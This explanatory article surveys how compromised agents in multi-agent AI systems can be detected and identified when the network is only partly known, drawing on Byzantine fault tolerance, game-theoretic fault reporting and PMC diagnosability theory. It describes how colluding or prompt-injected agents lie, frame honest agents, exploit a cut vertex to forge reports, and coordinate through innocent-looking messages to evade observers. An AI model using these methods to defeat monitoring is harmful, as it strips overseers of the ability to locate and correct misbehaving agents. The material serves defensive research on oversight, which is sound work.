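# Identifying compromised agents in multi-agent AI systems when the network is only partly known

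## What does it mean to locate a compromised agent in a network?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that act on their own and exchange work or messages. A compromised agent is one that departs from its prescribed behaviour, whether through a fault, an attack or its own choice. An honest agent follows its prescribed behaviour and reports what it observes. Locating a compromised agent means working out which member of the group is compromised. The other members usually hold the evidence, because they received its files or waited for its answers. But some of their reports may be false, and often nobody knows all the connections between agents. Game theorists, computer scientists and control engineers have studied versions of this problem since the 1960s.

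Take five agents, each running on a large language model, that prepare a company's sales summary. A collects the regional figures, B converts them to one currency, C adds them up, D writes the text, and E checks it and returns it to A. The work goes round a ring:

```
          A
        /   \
      E       B
       \     /
        D---C
```

Suppose five agents, A to E, work in a ring to compute a total, and each sees only what its two neighbours do. The total comes out ten times too large. B reports that C added wrongly, and C reports that B had already corrupted the figures. E is next to neither of them, so it has to rely on the other agents' reports. A, which watches B, clears it, while D, which watches C, accuses it. If only one of the five is compromised, E can conclude that it is C, since any other culprit would mean that at least two agents had lied. If D cleared C instead, the reports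 would fit two explanations equally well. A and B could be lying together to protect B, or C and D could be lying together to protect C.

E could name C only because it assumed a limit on how many agents were compromised. Exact results on the problem generally assume such a limit, called a fault bound and written t.

### Detection, identification, tolerance and failure attribution

When D accuses C, E establishes which agent is compromised, which is identification. When D clears C, E establishes only that some agent is compromised, which is detection. It is sometimes impossible to get from detection to identification. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commanding general who sends an order to two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack", but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander sent two different orders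 or Lieutenant 2 is lying about his. Lieutenant 1 knows that one of them is a traitor, but he will never learn which if the traitor lies consistently.

Detection can still be useful. In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009) treated it as a service that a system could run separately from its main work, though they noted that researchers knew little about detecting faults more serious than crashes.

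Tolerance means working correctly despite a compromised agent, and it doesn't require identifying that agent. Suppose the story has a third lieutenant. The commander sends his order to all three, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each obeys the majority of the three versions he has. If Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and misreports the order, Lieutenant 2 still has two true copies and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, all three lieutenants have the same three versions and so act alike. Lieutenant 2 acts correctly in both cases without learning who the traitor is, because he can't tell whether Lieutenant 3 lied or the commander sent Lieutenant 3 a different order. Lamport and colleagues proved that such schemes need at least 3t + 1 generals to withstand t traitors, as long as a traitor can pass on any message he likes.

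The drawback of masking is that it leaves the traitor in place. Four generals can tolerate one traitor, but the guarantee no longer holds if a second turns. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues), a standard reference for engineers, warns that masking faults can hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of spare capacity. Practical systems therefore generally combine masking with some form of detection.

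Failure attribution is a more recent task that is easy to mistake for identification. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) start from the complete log of a team of language-model agents that failed at a task. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contains several decisive mistakes, they blame the earliest. The answer is the agent that made that mistake and the step at which it occurred. In the ring, E's failure to catch the wrong total might also be decisive, but they would blame C, whose bad sum came first.

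An agent can be responsible in this sense because of an honest mistake. An agent that leaks a password while the team returns the right answer is compromised, but there is no failure to attribute. Attributing a failure is difficult even when no agent is lying. Three experts each needed between 23 and 31 hours to label the logs that Zhang and colleagues collected, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The best automatic method, which used models that newer ones have since surpassed, identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent.

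### What a link in the network stands for

What anyone can establish about a compromised agent depends on which agents can observe, test or message which others. These relationships form a graph, called the system's topology, in which the nodes are agents and each link joins a pair of them.

A link can represent observation, communication or influence. In the ring above, the same five links represent all three, and much of the theory makes a similar simplification. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), a study of when players can sustain cooperation over many rounds, players observe only their neighbours' moves and can send messages only to those neighbours. In real teams, the three kinds of link often differ. A supervising agent may read a worker's logs while the worker sees nothing of the supervisor. Two agents that never exchange a message may still influence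 each other by editing the same file. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by defining a multi-agent system as one whose members interact either through direct channels or by changing a shared environment.

The distinction matters because identifying a compromised agent requires an observer that saw something and a route for its report to reach the other agents, while damage can spread wherever one agent influences another. If C and E in the ring both wrote to a shared spreadsheet, C could spoil E's work without sending anything through D, and a map of messages would not show it.

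### Connectivity

A report that has to travel through other agents depends on them to pass it on faithfully, so the number of separate routes matters. In the ring, removing any one agent leaves the other four connected in a chain, but removing both A and C cuts B off from the rest. A graph is k-vertex-connected if it has more than k agents and stays connected after the removal of any k − 1 of them, so the ring is 2-vertex-connected but not 3-vertex-connected. A graph is k-edge-connected if it stays connected after the removal of any k − 1 links. The ring is also 2-edge-connected but not 3-edge-connected, because cutting one link turns it into a chain and cutting a second splits it in two.

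Now arrange five agents as two triangles that share one member:

```
      P           R
      | \       / |
      |   \   /   |
      |     M     |
      |   /   \   |
      | /       \ |
      Q           S
```

Without M, agents P and Q have no route to R and S. An agent whose removal splits the network is called a cut vertex, and because M is one, this graph is only 1-vertex-connected. If any one of the six links is removed, the other two sides of its triangle still join all three corners, so the network stays connected and the graph is 2-edge-connected.

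In 1927 the mathematician Karl Menger proved a theorem that relates these facts about removal to the routes between agents. For two agents with no direct link, the smallest number of other agents whose removal separates them equals the largest number of routes between them that share no intermediate agent. Likewise, the smallest number of links whose removal separates two agents equals the largest number of routes between them that share no link. A graph is therefore k-vertex-connected exactly when every two of its agents have k routes between them that share no intermediate agent.

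In the ring, A can reach C through B, or through E and D. In the two triangles, P can reach R through M, or through Q, M and S. Those two routes from P to R share no link, but both pass through M.

Suppose A sends C the same report both ways round the ring. A single compromised relay can alter only one copy, so C receives two different versions and can infer that either a relay altered one or A sent two different reports. With a third separate route and at most one compromised agent, C could accept the majority version. M has far more power than a relay in the ring because it can rewrite everything that passes between the triangles, and no agent on the far side has another copy to compare.

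*Fault Reporting in Partially Known Networks and Folk Theorems* (Tomala, 2011) proves that a protocol for publicly naming a player who misbehaves exists exactly when the network is 2-vertex-connected. If the players can share authentication keys, which let them check where a message came from, 2-edge-connectedness is enough.

### How much of the network anyone knows

The drawings show the whole network, which the agents themselves usually cannot see. Tomala's players know their own neighbours and nothing else about the network. With only that knowledge, the two example graphs can look identical to A and P, because each has two neighbours. P cannot tell that everything it hears from R or S has come through M.

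Suppose each agent also knows who its neighbours' neighbours are. P now learns that Q deals only with P and M, and can conclude that M stands between the two of them and everyone else. A learns that B works with C and that E works with D, but not whether C and D work with each other. If they do not, the ring is really a chain and B is a cut vertex. So a larger local view may expose a weak point in one network but be too limited to show whether another has one. Much of that view is also likely to come from what the neighbours report, and a compromised neighbour can invent or hide links.

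The agents may not even know how many of them there are. A fault bound such as "fewer than a third" then gives no definite number, and no agent can tell whether it has heard from everybody. One program may also pose as many agents, which is called a Sybil attack. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) rules this out by assuming a trusted authority that controls who may join and ties each member to one identity. That assumption is part of the paper's justification for bounding the number of bad members at all. Membership and links may also change over time. According to *Accountability in Dynamic Networks* (2016), the earlier proofs that took network constraints into account assumed either a fixed network or agents who know how probable each topology is at each moment.

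An outside observer, such as an engineer reading logs after the fact, has different gaps. Network engineers call the observer's task fault localization, which *A survey of fault localization techniques in computer networks* (Steinder and Sethi, 2004) defines as deducing the exact source of a failure from observed indications of failure. The engineer may know the whole topology and still lack half the messages. In the ring, B knows exactly what C did but has never seen D at work, whereas the engineer may know that all five agents exist but have no record of the step at which C added the figures. Zhang and colleagues used complete logs, which are the most favourable case.

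### How a compromised agent may behave

Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as a departure from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The definition of a fault has to leave room for judgement because one component's failure is a fault for the next component. For example, if B gives C figures in the wrong currency, C's total will be wrong even though C added them correctly.

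The simplest misbehaviour is a crash: the agent stops. Its neighbours may notice quickly, yet they can have trouble convincing anyone else. If C says that B never sent the file and B says that it did, a third agent faces what Aiyer and colleagues call a case of "he said/she said". (Lamport and colleagues avoided one part of this difficulty by assuming that the receiver can always detect a missing message.)

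A faulty agent keeps working but produces wrong or late results that nobody intended, as B would if its currency table were broken. Often every witness sees the same mistake, so their reports agree.

Selfish agents, which Aiyer and colleagues call rational, break the rules only when they benefit from doing so. For example, one might skip a demanding check if nobody is likely to notice. Incentives can restrain such agents by making it more beneficial to follow the rules.

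A Byzantine agent may do anything, including lying to one neighbour while being honest with another, and colluding with other compromised agents. The term also covers crashes and ordinary faults. Avižienis and colleagues use "Byzantine" more narrowly, for failures that look different to different users.

A system designed to tolerate Byzantine agents can also handle crashes and plain faults, provided that the number of compromised agents stays within the assumed bound. It may not handle selfishness, because every agent may have a motive to cut corners, and then, as Aiyer and colleagues point out, no bound on the number of deviating agents is tenable. Designing for Byzantine agents also requires more redundancy and more complicated machinery, which Avižienis and colleagues say can make a system less dependable overall.

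Language-model agents can misbehave in any of these ways. An agent that misreads a table is faulty. An agent compromised by a prompt injection, which is text placed in its input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, is best treated as Byzantine because the attacker may have told it to lie about what it did. A neighboring agent may see the same wrong number in either case.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

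Lamport and colleagues were thinking of malfunctioning computer components. Current interest in the problem comes from teams of AI agents that delegate work to one another, sometimes on behalf of different owners. *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, which describes research the Cooperative AI Foundation would like to fund, covers tools for tracing failures back to specific agents, interactions or chains of delegation. The methods must work under partial observation and with agents that answer to different people. A companion statement, *The Science of Agent Networks*, adds research on how well populations of agents withstand hostile subgroups and how safety varies with the topology of their interactions.

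In the foundation's earlier survey of the dangers, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that the failure of one component may be hard to detect or locate, and that weak authentication lets an attacker make someone else look guilty. Attacks can also spread from agent to agent, increasing the number of compromised agents during the search. On the difficulty of locating a failure, they cite the 1982 paper on the Byzantine generals but no experiment on AI agents. That paper reasonably supports the general point but leaves open how closely a team of language models resembles the generals.

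Schroeder de Witt and colleagues doubt that the resemblance to Byzantine faults is close, because classical work on those faults did not consider autonomous agents that talk in free-form natural language. They also raise a problem that a more complete map of the network would not solve. Agents may coordinate through messages that look innocent, so even an observer who reads every message cannot reliably tell that anything is wrong. They say that multi-agent systems make such dangers possible but that few people have yet observed them in practice.

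## Can neighbours' reports name one misbehaving agent when nobody knows the whole network?

Game theorists came to this question by asking how a group can punish a member who breaks an agreement when only a few of the others saw it happen. Tomala's answer assumes the least about what the agents know. The players in this model perform tasks repeatedly, know who their neighbours are, and observe what they do. Nava adds in a survey of the field, *Repeated Games and Networks* (2015), that the players know how many of them there are. Whenever a player chooses a faulty action, a communication protocol starts. Its rules set what each player sends, for how many rounds, and what the player concludes at the end. The protocol succeeds if it publicly reveals who was at fault.

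Tomala proved that such a protocol exists if and only if the network is 2-vertex-connected. If the players may share suitably distributed authentication keys, the network need only be 2-edge-connected.

*Repeated proximity games* (Renault and Tomala, 1998) had already arrived at the 2-connectedness condition for players who know the whole network. Those players had no separate channel for messages and signalled through their actions. Everyone who watches an action sees the same thing, so each player in effect sent one message to all its neighbours. *Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) places Tomala's later model in the same class, where players can speak only to their neighbours and must tell all of them the same thing. The 2-connectedness condition depends largely on that restriction, as the ring shows.

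### A true accusation and a false one

In the same ring of A, B, C, D and E, at most one agent is compromised. Each agent reports on its two neighbours and passes on what it receives.

C adds the figures wrongly, and B and D both see it. B tells A, D tells E, and A and E pass the reports to each other. A and E have now each received the accusation by two routes, so both can name C, because C could be innocent only if at least two agents were lying. C may deny the error, but its denials can reach A and E only through B and D, who saw it. The other four agents can still communicate without C.

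A false accusation is harder to trace. This time every agent has done its work properly, but C tells D that B has accused A. E, which watches A, reports that A did nothing wrong. D can rule out A, because if A were guilty, E would be lying too, and only one agent is misbehaving. Either B lied to C, or C misquoted B. To help decide which, D asks what B told A, and learns through E that B told A everything was fine.

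If B can send its two neighbours different messages, A, D and E can't tell from this answer whether B or C is compromised. B may be compromised and have told A one thing and C another, or B may be honest and a compromised C may have invented the accusation. Asking more questions doesn't help, because a compromised B can keep behaving towards A like an honest agent that C has misquoted, and a compromised C can keep behaving towards D like an honest agent that repeats what it heard. A, D and E therefore receive the same messages in both cases.

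If B must send both neighbours the same message, A would also have heard any accusation B made against it. The two accounts of B's message differ, so some agent altered one of them. D can rule out that A or E suppressed a real accusation, because B would then be honest, A would really have misbehaved, and E would be lying on A's behalf. C must therefore have altered its account, so D names C. If B did accuse A, A's account agrees with C's, and D names B.

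E needs one more exchange than D because it heard C's statement only through D, which could have changed it. But C also sent the statement to B, and B's account of it reaches E through A.

In *Probabilistic reliability and privacy of communication using multicast in general neighbor networks*, Renault and Tomala (2007) compared the two ways of sending messages in general networks. If agents can send each neighbour a different message, one honest agent can reliably reach another only if, for any two sets of suspects, some route avoids both. With a single compromised relay, this requires three separate routes, and the ring has only two. Renault and Tomala found that, in their setting, requiring agents to send all neighbours the same message hurts a compromised agent more than it helps, even though the agent also overhears more.

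### Proving what an agent said

D could resolve the accusation because E had also watched A, but many messages have no second witness. Suppose B wants to tell D whether the currency table has changed, and D hears "yes" through C but "no" through A and E. B sent everyone the same answer, but D cannot tell whether C altered it or whether A or E did.

The remedy in the 2007 paper uses a random number. Applied to the ring, it works as follows.

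1. C picks a number at random from a large set and sends it to B and D.
2. If the answer is yes, B repeats the number. If the answer is no, B sends a blank that everyone agreed on beforehand.
3. A and E carry whatever B sent round to D. If it matches C's number, D concludes that the answer is yes.

A compromised C may choose any number, but B and D still hear the same one, so a "yes" produces a match. If the answer is no and the compromised agent is A or E, that agent has to guess a number it never heard, and with a million possible numbers its chance of success is one in a million. But the test separates only these two situations. A compromised C could pick the blank as its number and make a "no" look like a "yes". The full protocol therefore runs a suitable test for each pair of explanations that D needs to tell apart. It gives D the right answer with a probability as close to 1 as the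 designer wants, but never with certainty.

The trick fails if A is also a neighbour of C, because A then hears the number. *Robust communication on networks* (Laclau, Renou and Venel, 2020) avoids this by letting an agent message any group of its neighbours, from just one to all of them, with everyone in the group knowing who else received the message. If agents could only send private messages, or could only address all their neighbours at once, two separate routes would not always be enough.

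### The agent in the middle

In the two triangles, everything that P and Q hear from R and S comes through M. If R misbehaved, an honest M would tell P and Q so and add that S confirms it. If R did nothing wrong, a compromised M can work out what S would have sent if R had misbehaved, and give P and Q the same report. P and Q therefore receive identical messages whether the single compromised agent is R or M.

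Laclau and colleagues use this argument to show that an agent at a cut vertex can defeat any protocol for carrying a message past it. Extra rounds don't help, because M can simulate those too. Random numbers sent from the far side don't help either, because they all pass through M.

Tomala's authentication keys are secrets that agents receive in advance and use to check who wrote a message. (Some of the later papers also use "authentication key" for something different, a random number like the one C sent above.) If P shares one key with R and another with S, M can no longer forge S's confirmation. M can still withhold or garble what S sends, but S's message also goes to R, and R can send P a copy under the key it shares with P. If the copy passes the check and the original arrives garbled or not at all, P knows that M interfered. If M blocks both, P can still blame M, because otherwise R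 and S would both have had to misbehave.

This works because two links, M–R and M–S, connect M to the far triangle, so M would have to silence two agents, and each can report on the other. It also depends on who holds which keys. *Reliable communication over partially authenticated networks* (1999) treats the pairs that share keys as a second graph, which may differ greatly from the communication graph, and characterises reliable communication in terms of both graphs. Tomala proves that some distribution of keys works on a 2-edge-connected network, but a careless one may not. Unlike shared keys, digital signatures let any agent check who wrote a message.

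### An agent with one neighbour

If a sixth agent, F, joins the network with a link only to A, then only A sees what F does. If A says that F misbehaved and F says that A is lying, the other four agents can't tell which of the two is compromised. With keys, F's denial can reach them intact, but they still can't check whether it is true. This network fails both of Tomala's conditions, because removing either A or the link between A and F cuts F off from the other agents.

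Letting everyone speak to everyone would not solve the problem either. Nava reports that Ben-Porath and Kahneman studied players who could make public announcements in 1996. To sustain cooperation whatever the payoffs, each player still needed at least two observers, so that the group could punish inconsistent announcements. A single observer was enough only when the players gave the distant future as much weight as the present.

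What the observers see also matters. So far each agent has seen which neighbour acted wrongly. Nava describes later work by Laclau on players who notice only that their own results have suffered, though they can write to anyone. In that case, cooperation can be enforced for every set of payoffs only if no two players have the same neighbours, not counting each other. The ring of five meets this condition. The two triangles do not, because P and Q each have M as their only other neighbour. When M's results suffer, M cannot tell whether P or Q is responsible, and each can blame the other.

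### A protocol step by step

Laclau and colleagues give a complete protocol for the smallest interesting ring: a sender, a receiver and two relays between them. In the first of six stages, the sender announces its message to both relays. In each of the other five, each relay repeats the message and attaches a fresh random number. The sender hears both relays, and if one changes the message, the sender raises an alarm containing that relay's name, the stage, and the number that relay attached. The other relay then repeats the alarm in every later stage.

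The receiver immediately accepts any message that both relays send in the same stage. Otherwise, it accepts a message that one relay has sent three times, unless the other relay has meanwhile delivered an alarm with the right number for the first of those three transmissions.

At most one agent misbehaves in each stage, but it can be a different agent each time. Over five stages, one of the two relays therefore misbehaves at most twice and sends the true message at least three times. A relay that lies three times gets caught, because the other relay is honest in those stages and passes on the alarm. A relay also cannot frame an honest one, because it never heard the number it would need to quote.

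Benso's *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* adapts this scheme to name a culprit. This is harder because agents far from the misdeed do not know that anything has happened, so they cannot know when the protocol began. An agent may also start the protocol with an invented accusation.

Write n′ for the number of agents on the longest cycle in the network. After a misdeed, the protocol divides time into n′ − 3 blocks of 2n′ − 3 periods each, and its total length is

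L = 1 + (n′ − 3)(2n′ − 3).

This gives 6 for a ring of four, which matches the six stages above. It gives 1 + 2 × 7 = 15 periods for the ring of five and 120 for a ring of ten. Each accusation includes the period of the alleged misdeed, and a distant agent can use this to work out when the blocks begin and end.

When C misbehaves in the ring of five, the first block goes like this:

- B and D, who saw it, send "C, period 0" to their neighbours in each of the seven periods, with a new random number every time. A and E have nothing to report yet, so they send empty messages, also with random numbers.
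- An agent that catches a neighbour lying sends an alarm with the neighbour's name, the period of the lie, and the number attached to it. Other agents pass the alarm on. An agent that failed to forward one when it should have does so a period late.
- At the end of the block, A counts. It believes the accusation if B has sent it at least n′ − 1 = 4 times and if E has not delivered an alarm, with the right number for the first of those four, by the time of the fourth. E applies the same rule to what it heard from D.

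An agent that believes the accusation starts the next block as one that knows, and repeats it to others.

Benso's first lemma is that no agent ever believes a false accusation. The threshold of four gives an alarm just enough time to travel round the ring. If B falsely accuses C, it must repeat the lie in four periods to convince A. Only one agent misbehaves in any period, so C, D and E are honest in those four. C hears the first lie and sends an alarm by the second, D passes it on by the third, and E by the fourth. A checks the number and discards the accusation.

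The second lemma states that at least one more agent learns of a real misdeed in each block. In the proof, to stop A from learning of it, B must fail to repeat the accusation or C must spread false alarms about B, and the two of them need at least four periods of misbehaviour to succeed. D and C also need at least four periods to stop E from learning of it. Stopping both A and E would therefore take at least eight periods, but the block has only seven, with at most one liar in each, so at least one of them should learn of the misdeed.

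This count treats the lies on the two sides as separate, but in the first block they need not be. C, the original culprit, is next to both B and D and hears both their numbers, so in a single period it can send D a false alarm about B and send B a false alarm about D. Under the rules as written, four such periods appear to be enough to stop both A and E from learning anything, and C could do the same in the second block. The printed proof does not cover this case. The four-agent protocol of Laclau and colleagues avoids the problem because its receiver accepts at once whatever both relays say, but Benso's decoding rule has no such clause. The gap may well be repairable, and Tomala's earlier theorems do not depend on it. Until someone repairs it, the 15-period figure is safest to read as the protocol's length when the culprit does not also attack both of its witnesses.

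Benso also assumes much more knowledge than Tomala does. The whole description of the game, including the network, is common knowledge. The agents need that information because n′ determines the length of the blocks. They also need to know distances, because one way to catch a liar is to notice that it is reporting a misdeed too far away for it to have heard of yet. In the sender-and-receiver protocol, each relay has to know only its two neighbours on the route and the total number of agents on the two routes, although somebody must have chosen those routes.

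Even under Tomala's weaker assumption, an agent that knows only its neighbours cannot check whether its network is 2-vertex-connected, which is the condition under which the theorem guarantees a protocol.

### Why a selfish agent would follow the rules

All these protocols came out of work on folk theorems. A folk theorem states that players who interact repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. An outcome is sustained if no player gains by being the only one to depart from the agreed behaviour. Renault and Tomala proved such a theorem for 2-connected networks. Laclau proved one for four players under a stricter standard, which also requires that players find it worthwhile to carry out their threats when the time comes. Benso extends that stricter version to any number of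 players, provided the game leaves enough room to adjust each player's payoff separately.

The strategy has four phases. Players cooperate until somebody misbehaves. They then spend L periods spreading the culprit's name while otherwise carrying on as before. Next they punish the culprit by holding its payoff to the lowest level they can, which the theory sets at zero for convenience. Finally they reward the punishers.

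In an invented example, an agent in the ring earns 2 in each period of cooperation and could earn 10 once by cheating, a gain of 8. It then earns the usual 2 in each of the next 15 periods, before a five-period punishment in which it loses 2 per period, or 10 in all. If the agent values later periods as much as the present one, it loses more than it gains by cheating. If each period counts for 1 percent less than the one before, the delayed punishment is equivalent to an immediate loss of about 8.3, still just enough to deter cheating. At 5 percent the equivalent loss is about 4, so the agent gains by cheating unless the punishment lasts longer. The deterrent therefore weakens as the network takes longer to name a culprit, and by the formula for L that time grows roughly with the square of the longest cycle's length.

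Punishing may also hurt the punishers, so each later receives a bonus. To award the bonuses correctly, the group has to know what each punisher did, and only the neighbours saw that. The agents therefore run the communication protocol again to share these records. With a five-period punishment, the ring needs 2 × 15 + 5 = 35 periods from the misdeed until everyone has the complete record.

The strategy removes any benefit from lying but doesn't reward agents for telling the truth. If no false accusation ever convinces anyone and no lie stops a true one, lying leaves an agent's future payoff unchanged. Laclau and colleagues say explicitly that their analysis relies on this kind of indifference. It also relies on the assumption, shared by all these models, that sending messages doesn't lower an agent's payoff. If reporting lowered it even slightly, an indifferent agent would stay silent, and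 these protocols require many reports. Laclau and colleagues note that a network with three routes of two relays each needs 28 rounds of communication, which they translate into more than a hundred meetings for a human organisation.

### When more than one agent misbehaves

The assumption of at most one deviator is less restrictive here than it sounds, because a different agent may deviate in each period. A majority vote over three separate routes works if the same single agent is compromised throughout, but it can fail if the deviator changes. Suppose the sender in the three-route network reports that C is the culprit. A relay on the first route changes the name to B, and in the next round a relay on the second route changes it to D, so the receiver gets B, D and C. It would have got the same three names if the sender had reported B, a relay on the third route had changed it to C, and the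 second route had again delivered D. According to Laclau and colleagues, voting would be safe in this network with two more routes. Their own protocol needs only two routes in total but takes many more rounds.

The reasoning that identifies one compromised agent can blame an honest one when two agents misbehave at the same time. Suppose C adds wrongly and D covers for it, so B truthfully accuses C and D denies the accusation. An agent that assumes a single culprit concludes that B is lying, because C could be guilty only if D were compromised too. With separate evidence that the total was wrong, which E had in the original example, the agent could at least tell that its assumption had failed.

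Renault and Tomala worked out exactly when one honest agent can get a message to another past any fixed set of up to t colluding relays, if every agent must send the same message to all its neighbours. The number of messages in their protocols grows exponentially when t is large, and whether efficient protocols exist was an open problem when they wrote. Delivering a report is also not enough to name a culprit, because the agent that wrote it may be one of the colluders.

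Benso conjectures, but does not prove, that a modified protocol should identify k deviators in each period if the network is 2k-connected. For two deviators, this condition calls for a 4-connected network, which five agents can form only if each is linked to all the others.

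## How many compromised agents can be located exactly by having agents test one another?

Players in the folk theorems had to send accusations through one another, so a compromised player could alter them on the way. Computer engineers studied an easier setting, in which a central reader receives every report directly. For a team of AI agents, this reader could be a logging program that the team's owner runs.

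The standard model comes from Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, which appeared in a journal the next year. Engineers call it the PMC model. Its inventors expected future computers to consist of chips that nobody could take apart for diagnosis but that could test one another. The model has four rules:

- An honest agent's test always gives the right answer.
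- A compromised agent may report anything about the agents it tests.
- No agent switches between honest and compromised while the tests run.
- At most t agents are compromised.

The first rule is a strong assumption that language-model agents may not satisfy. The second treats compromised agents as Byzantine. In *Corruption Detection on Networks*, Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2018) apply the same model to agencies and banks that audit each other, and note that a corrupt member may tell the truth about some neighbours to build a good record.

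The reader knows who tests whom and sees the syndrome, which is the full set of test results. A test plan is t-diagnosable if, whenever at most t agents are compromised, the reader can work out exactly which ones from the syndrome.

### Two conditions that every test plan must meet

The reader can always decide between two possible sets of compromised agents if some agent outside both sets tests an agent that belongs to only one of them. That tester is honest whichever set is correct, so the reader can rely on its report to choose between them. If there is no such tester, the compromised agents can arrange their reports so that both sets produce the same syndrome. Lai, Tan and colleagues (2005), in *Conditional Diagnosability Measures for Large Multiprocessor Systems*, trace this rule to Dahbura and Masson. Both conditions that Preparata and colleagues proved follow from it.

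The first condition is that n, the number of agents, must be at least 2t + 1. With four agents and t = 2, A and B can vouch for each other and accuse C and D, while C and D do the reverse. Either pair could be the honest one, and more tests among the four would not help because there is no fifth agent to break the tie.

The second condition is that every agent needs at least t testers. Suppose t = 2 and only B tests A. If B is compromised, the reader has no reliable report on A, so it cannot tell whether only B is compromised or both A and B are.

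If every agent tests every other agent, the first condition is also sufficient. At least t + 1 agents are honest, and they all vouch for one another. Agents that vouch for each other in a closed loop are either all honest or all compromised, because an agent that vouches for a compromised one must be compromised too. Since at most t agents are compromised, a loop of t + 1 agents must be honest, and its verdicts on the remaining agents can be trusted.

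Having every agent test every other agent is wasteful, however. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that the two conditions are enough whenever no two agents test each other.

### Five agents, two of them compromised

Preparata and colleagues drew a plan for five units in which each tests the next two. A tests B and C, B tests C and D, C tests D and E, D tests E and A, and E tests A and B. The plan is 2-diagnosable because every unit has two testers and no two units test each other.

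Suppose C and D are compromised. They cover for each other and accuse every honest agent they test:

| Tester | Report on the next agent | Report on the one after |
|---|---|---|
| A | B is honest | C is compromised |
| B | C is compromised | D is compromised |
| C | D is honest | E is compromised |
| D | E is compromised | A is compromised |
| E | A is honest | B is honest |

There are 16 sets of at most two agents: the empty set, five single agents and ten pairs. An honest agent never accuses another honest agent, so in every accusation the accuser, the accused or both must be compromised. Of the six accusations in the table, C is involved in three, D in three, and A, B and E in two each. That rules out the empty set and every single agent. C and D are the only pair that can account for all six. The remaining reports are consistent with this, since A and E vouch only for honest agents,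 and C's report that D is honest is unreliable if C is compromised.

C and D could lie less conspicuously by vouching for everyone they test. The only accusations left would then be A's against C and B's against C and D. These could be explained if the compromised pair were C and D, B and C, or A and B. But the pair cannot be B and C, because A would then be honest, and A vouches for B. It cannot be A and B either, because E would then be honest, and E vouches for both. C and D are again the only possible pair.

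Now suppose that A, B and E are compromised, and C and D are honest. C truthfully reports that D is honest and E is compromised, and D truthfully accuses E and A. The three colluders vouch for one another and accuse C and D. These reports match the table above exactly. A reader that assumes at most two agents are compromised will wrongly name C and D, and cannot detect the error from the syndrome.

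### When agents test each other

In many networks, linked agents test each other, and the two conditions may then not be enough. Suppose A, B, C and D all test one another, and A and B also test E. This network meets both conditions, with five agents and at least two testers for each. But A and B can still accuse C and D while C and D accuse A and B, and E can't settle which pair is compromised because it tests nobody.

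Hakimi and Amin's general theorem adds a third condition to exclude such cases. For every p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p agents must together test more than p agents outside it. If such a group is honest but tests only p outsiders, those p could all be compromised. The other 2(t − p) agents could then split into two halves that accuse each other, and no honest agent outside the halves would have tested any of them. In the example above, E is a group of one that tests nobody, so the condition fails at p = 0.

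Lai and colleagues give an equivalent condition for networks in which every link carries tests both ways. If any p agents are removed, with p less than t, each remaining connected piece must contain at least 2(t − p) + 1 agents. This ensures that if the removed agents are all compromised, every remaining piece still has an honest majority.

The ring of five meets the condition for t = 2, because removing one agent leaves a chain of four and only three are required. The reader can therefore identify two colluding agents in the ring if both neighbours test each agent and all reports arrive intact. The two triangles that share M meet the condition only for t = 1. Removing M leaves two pieces of two agents each, and if M and P are compromised, the reader cannot rule out that the pair is M and Q instead. But the reader can now identify M if it is the only compromised agent, which was not possible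 when all reports between the triangles had to go through M.

Large networks with few links do badly on this measure. A ten-dimensional hypercube, a common layout for parallel computers, has 1,024 processors with ten neighbours each, but it is only 10-diagnosable. Lai and colleagues raised the figure to 33 by assuming that every processor has at least one working neighbour. *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (2025) studies the bound when every honest agent has at least g honest neighbours, and *The cyclic diagnosability of Cayley graphs generated by transposition triangle-free unicyclic graphs* (2026) studies another restricted measure. Such assumptions are reasonable for random breakdowns but much less safe against an attacker who picks the targets, because the attacker can surround an agent in that hypercube by compromising just its ten neighbours.

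### Decoding a syndrome

Checking every possible set of culprits soon becomes impractical. With 100 agents and t = 10 there are more than 17 trillion sets of exactly ten. Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal (1994), in *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems*, set out the reasoning behind the standard shortcut:

1. Assume that one agent is honest and trace what follows. Everyone it vouches for is honest, and so is everyone they vouch for. Anyone these agents accuse is compromised, as is anyone who accuses them or vouches for a compromised agent.
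2. If the assumption leads to the conclusion that the agent itself is compromised, mark it as compromised.
3. Otherwise, link the agent to every agent that its honesty would convict. Repeat for all agents.
4. Find the smallest set of agents that touches every link. In a t-diagnosable plan with at most t culprits, this set, together with any agents marked in step 2, is the answer.

In the table, if C is honest, then A, B and E must be compromised, and the same is true if D is honest. This gives six links, and each one includes C or D. When C and D lie quietly, step 2 is enough to identify both. C vouches for E, E vouches for B, and B accuses C, so C cannot be honest. The same reasoning applies to D.

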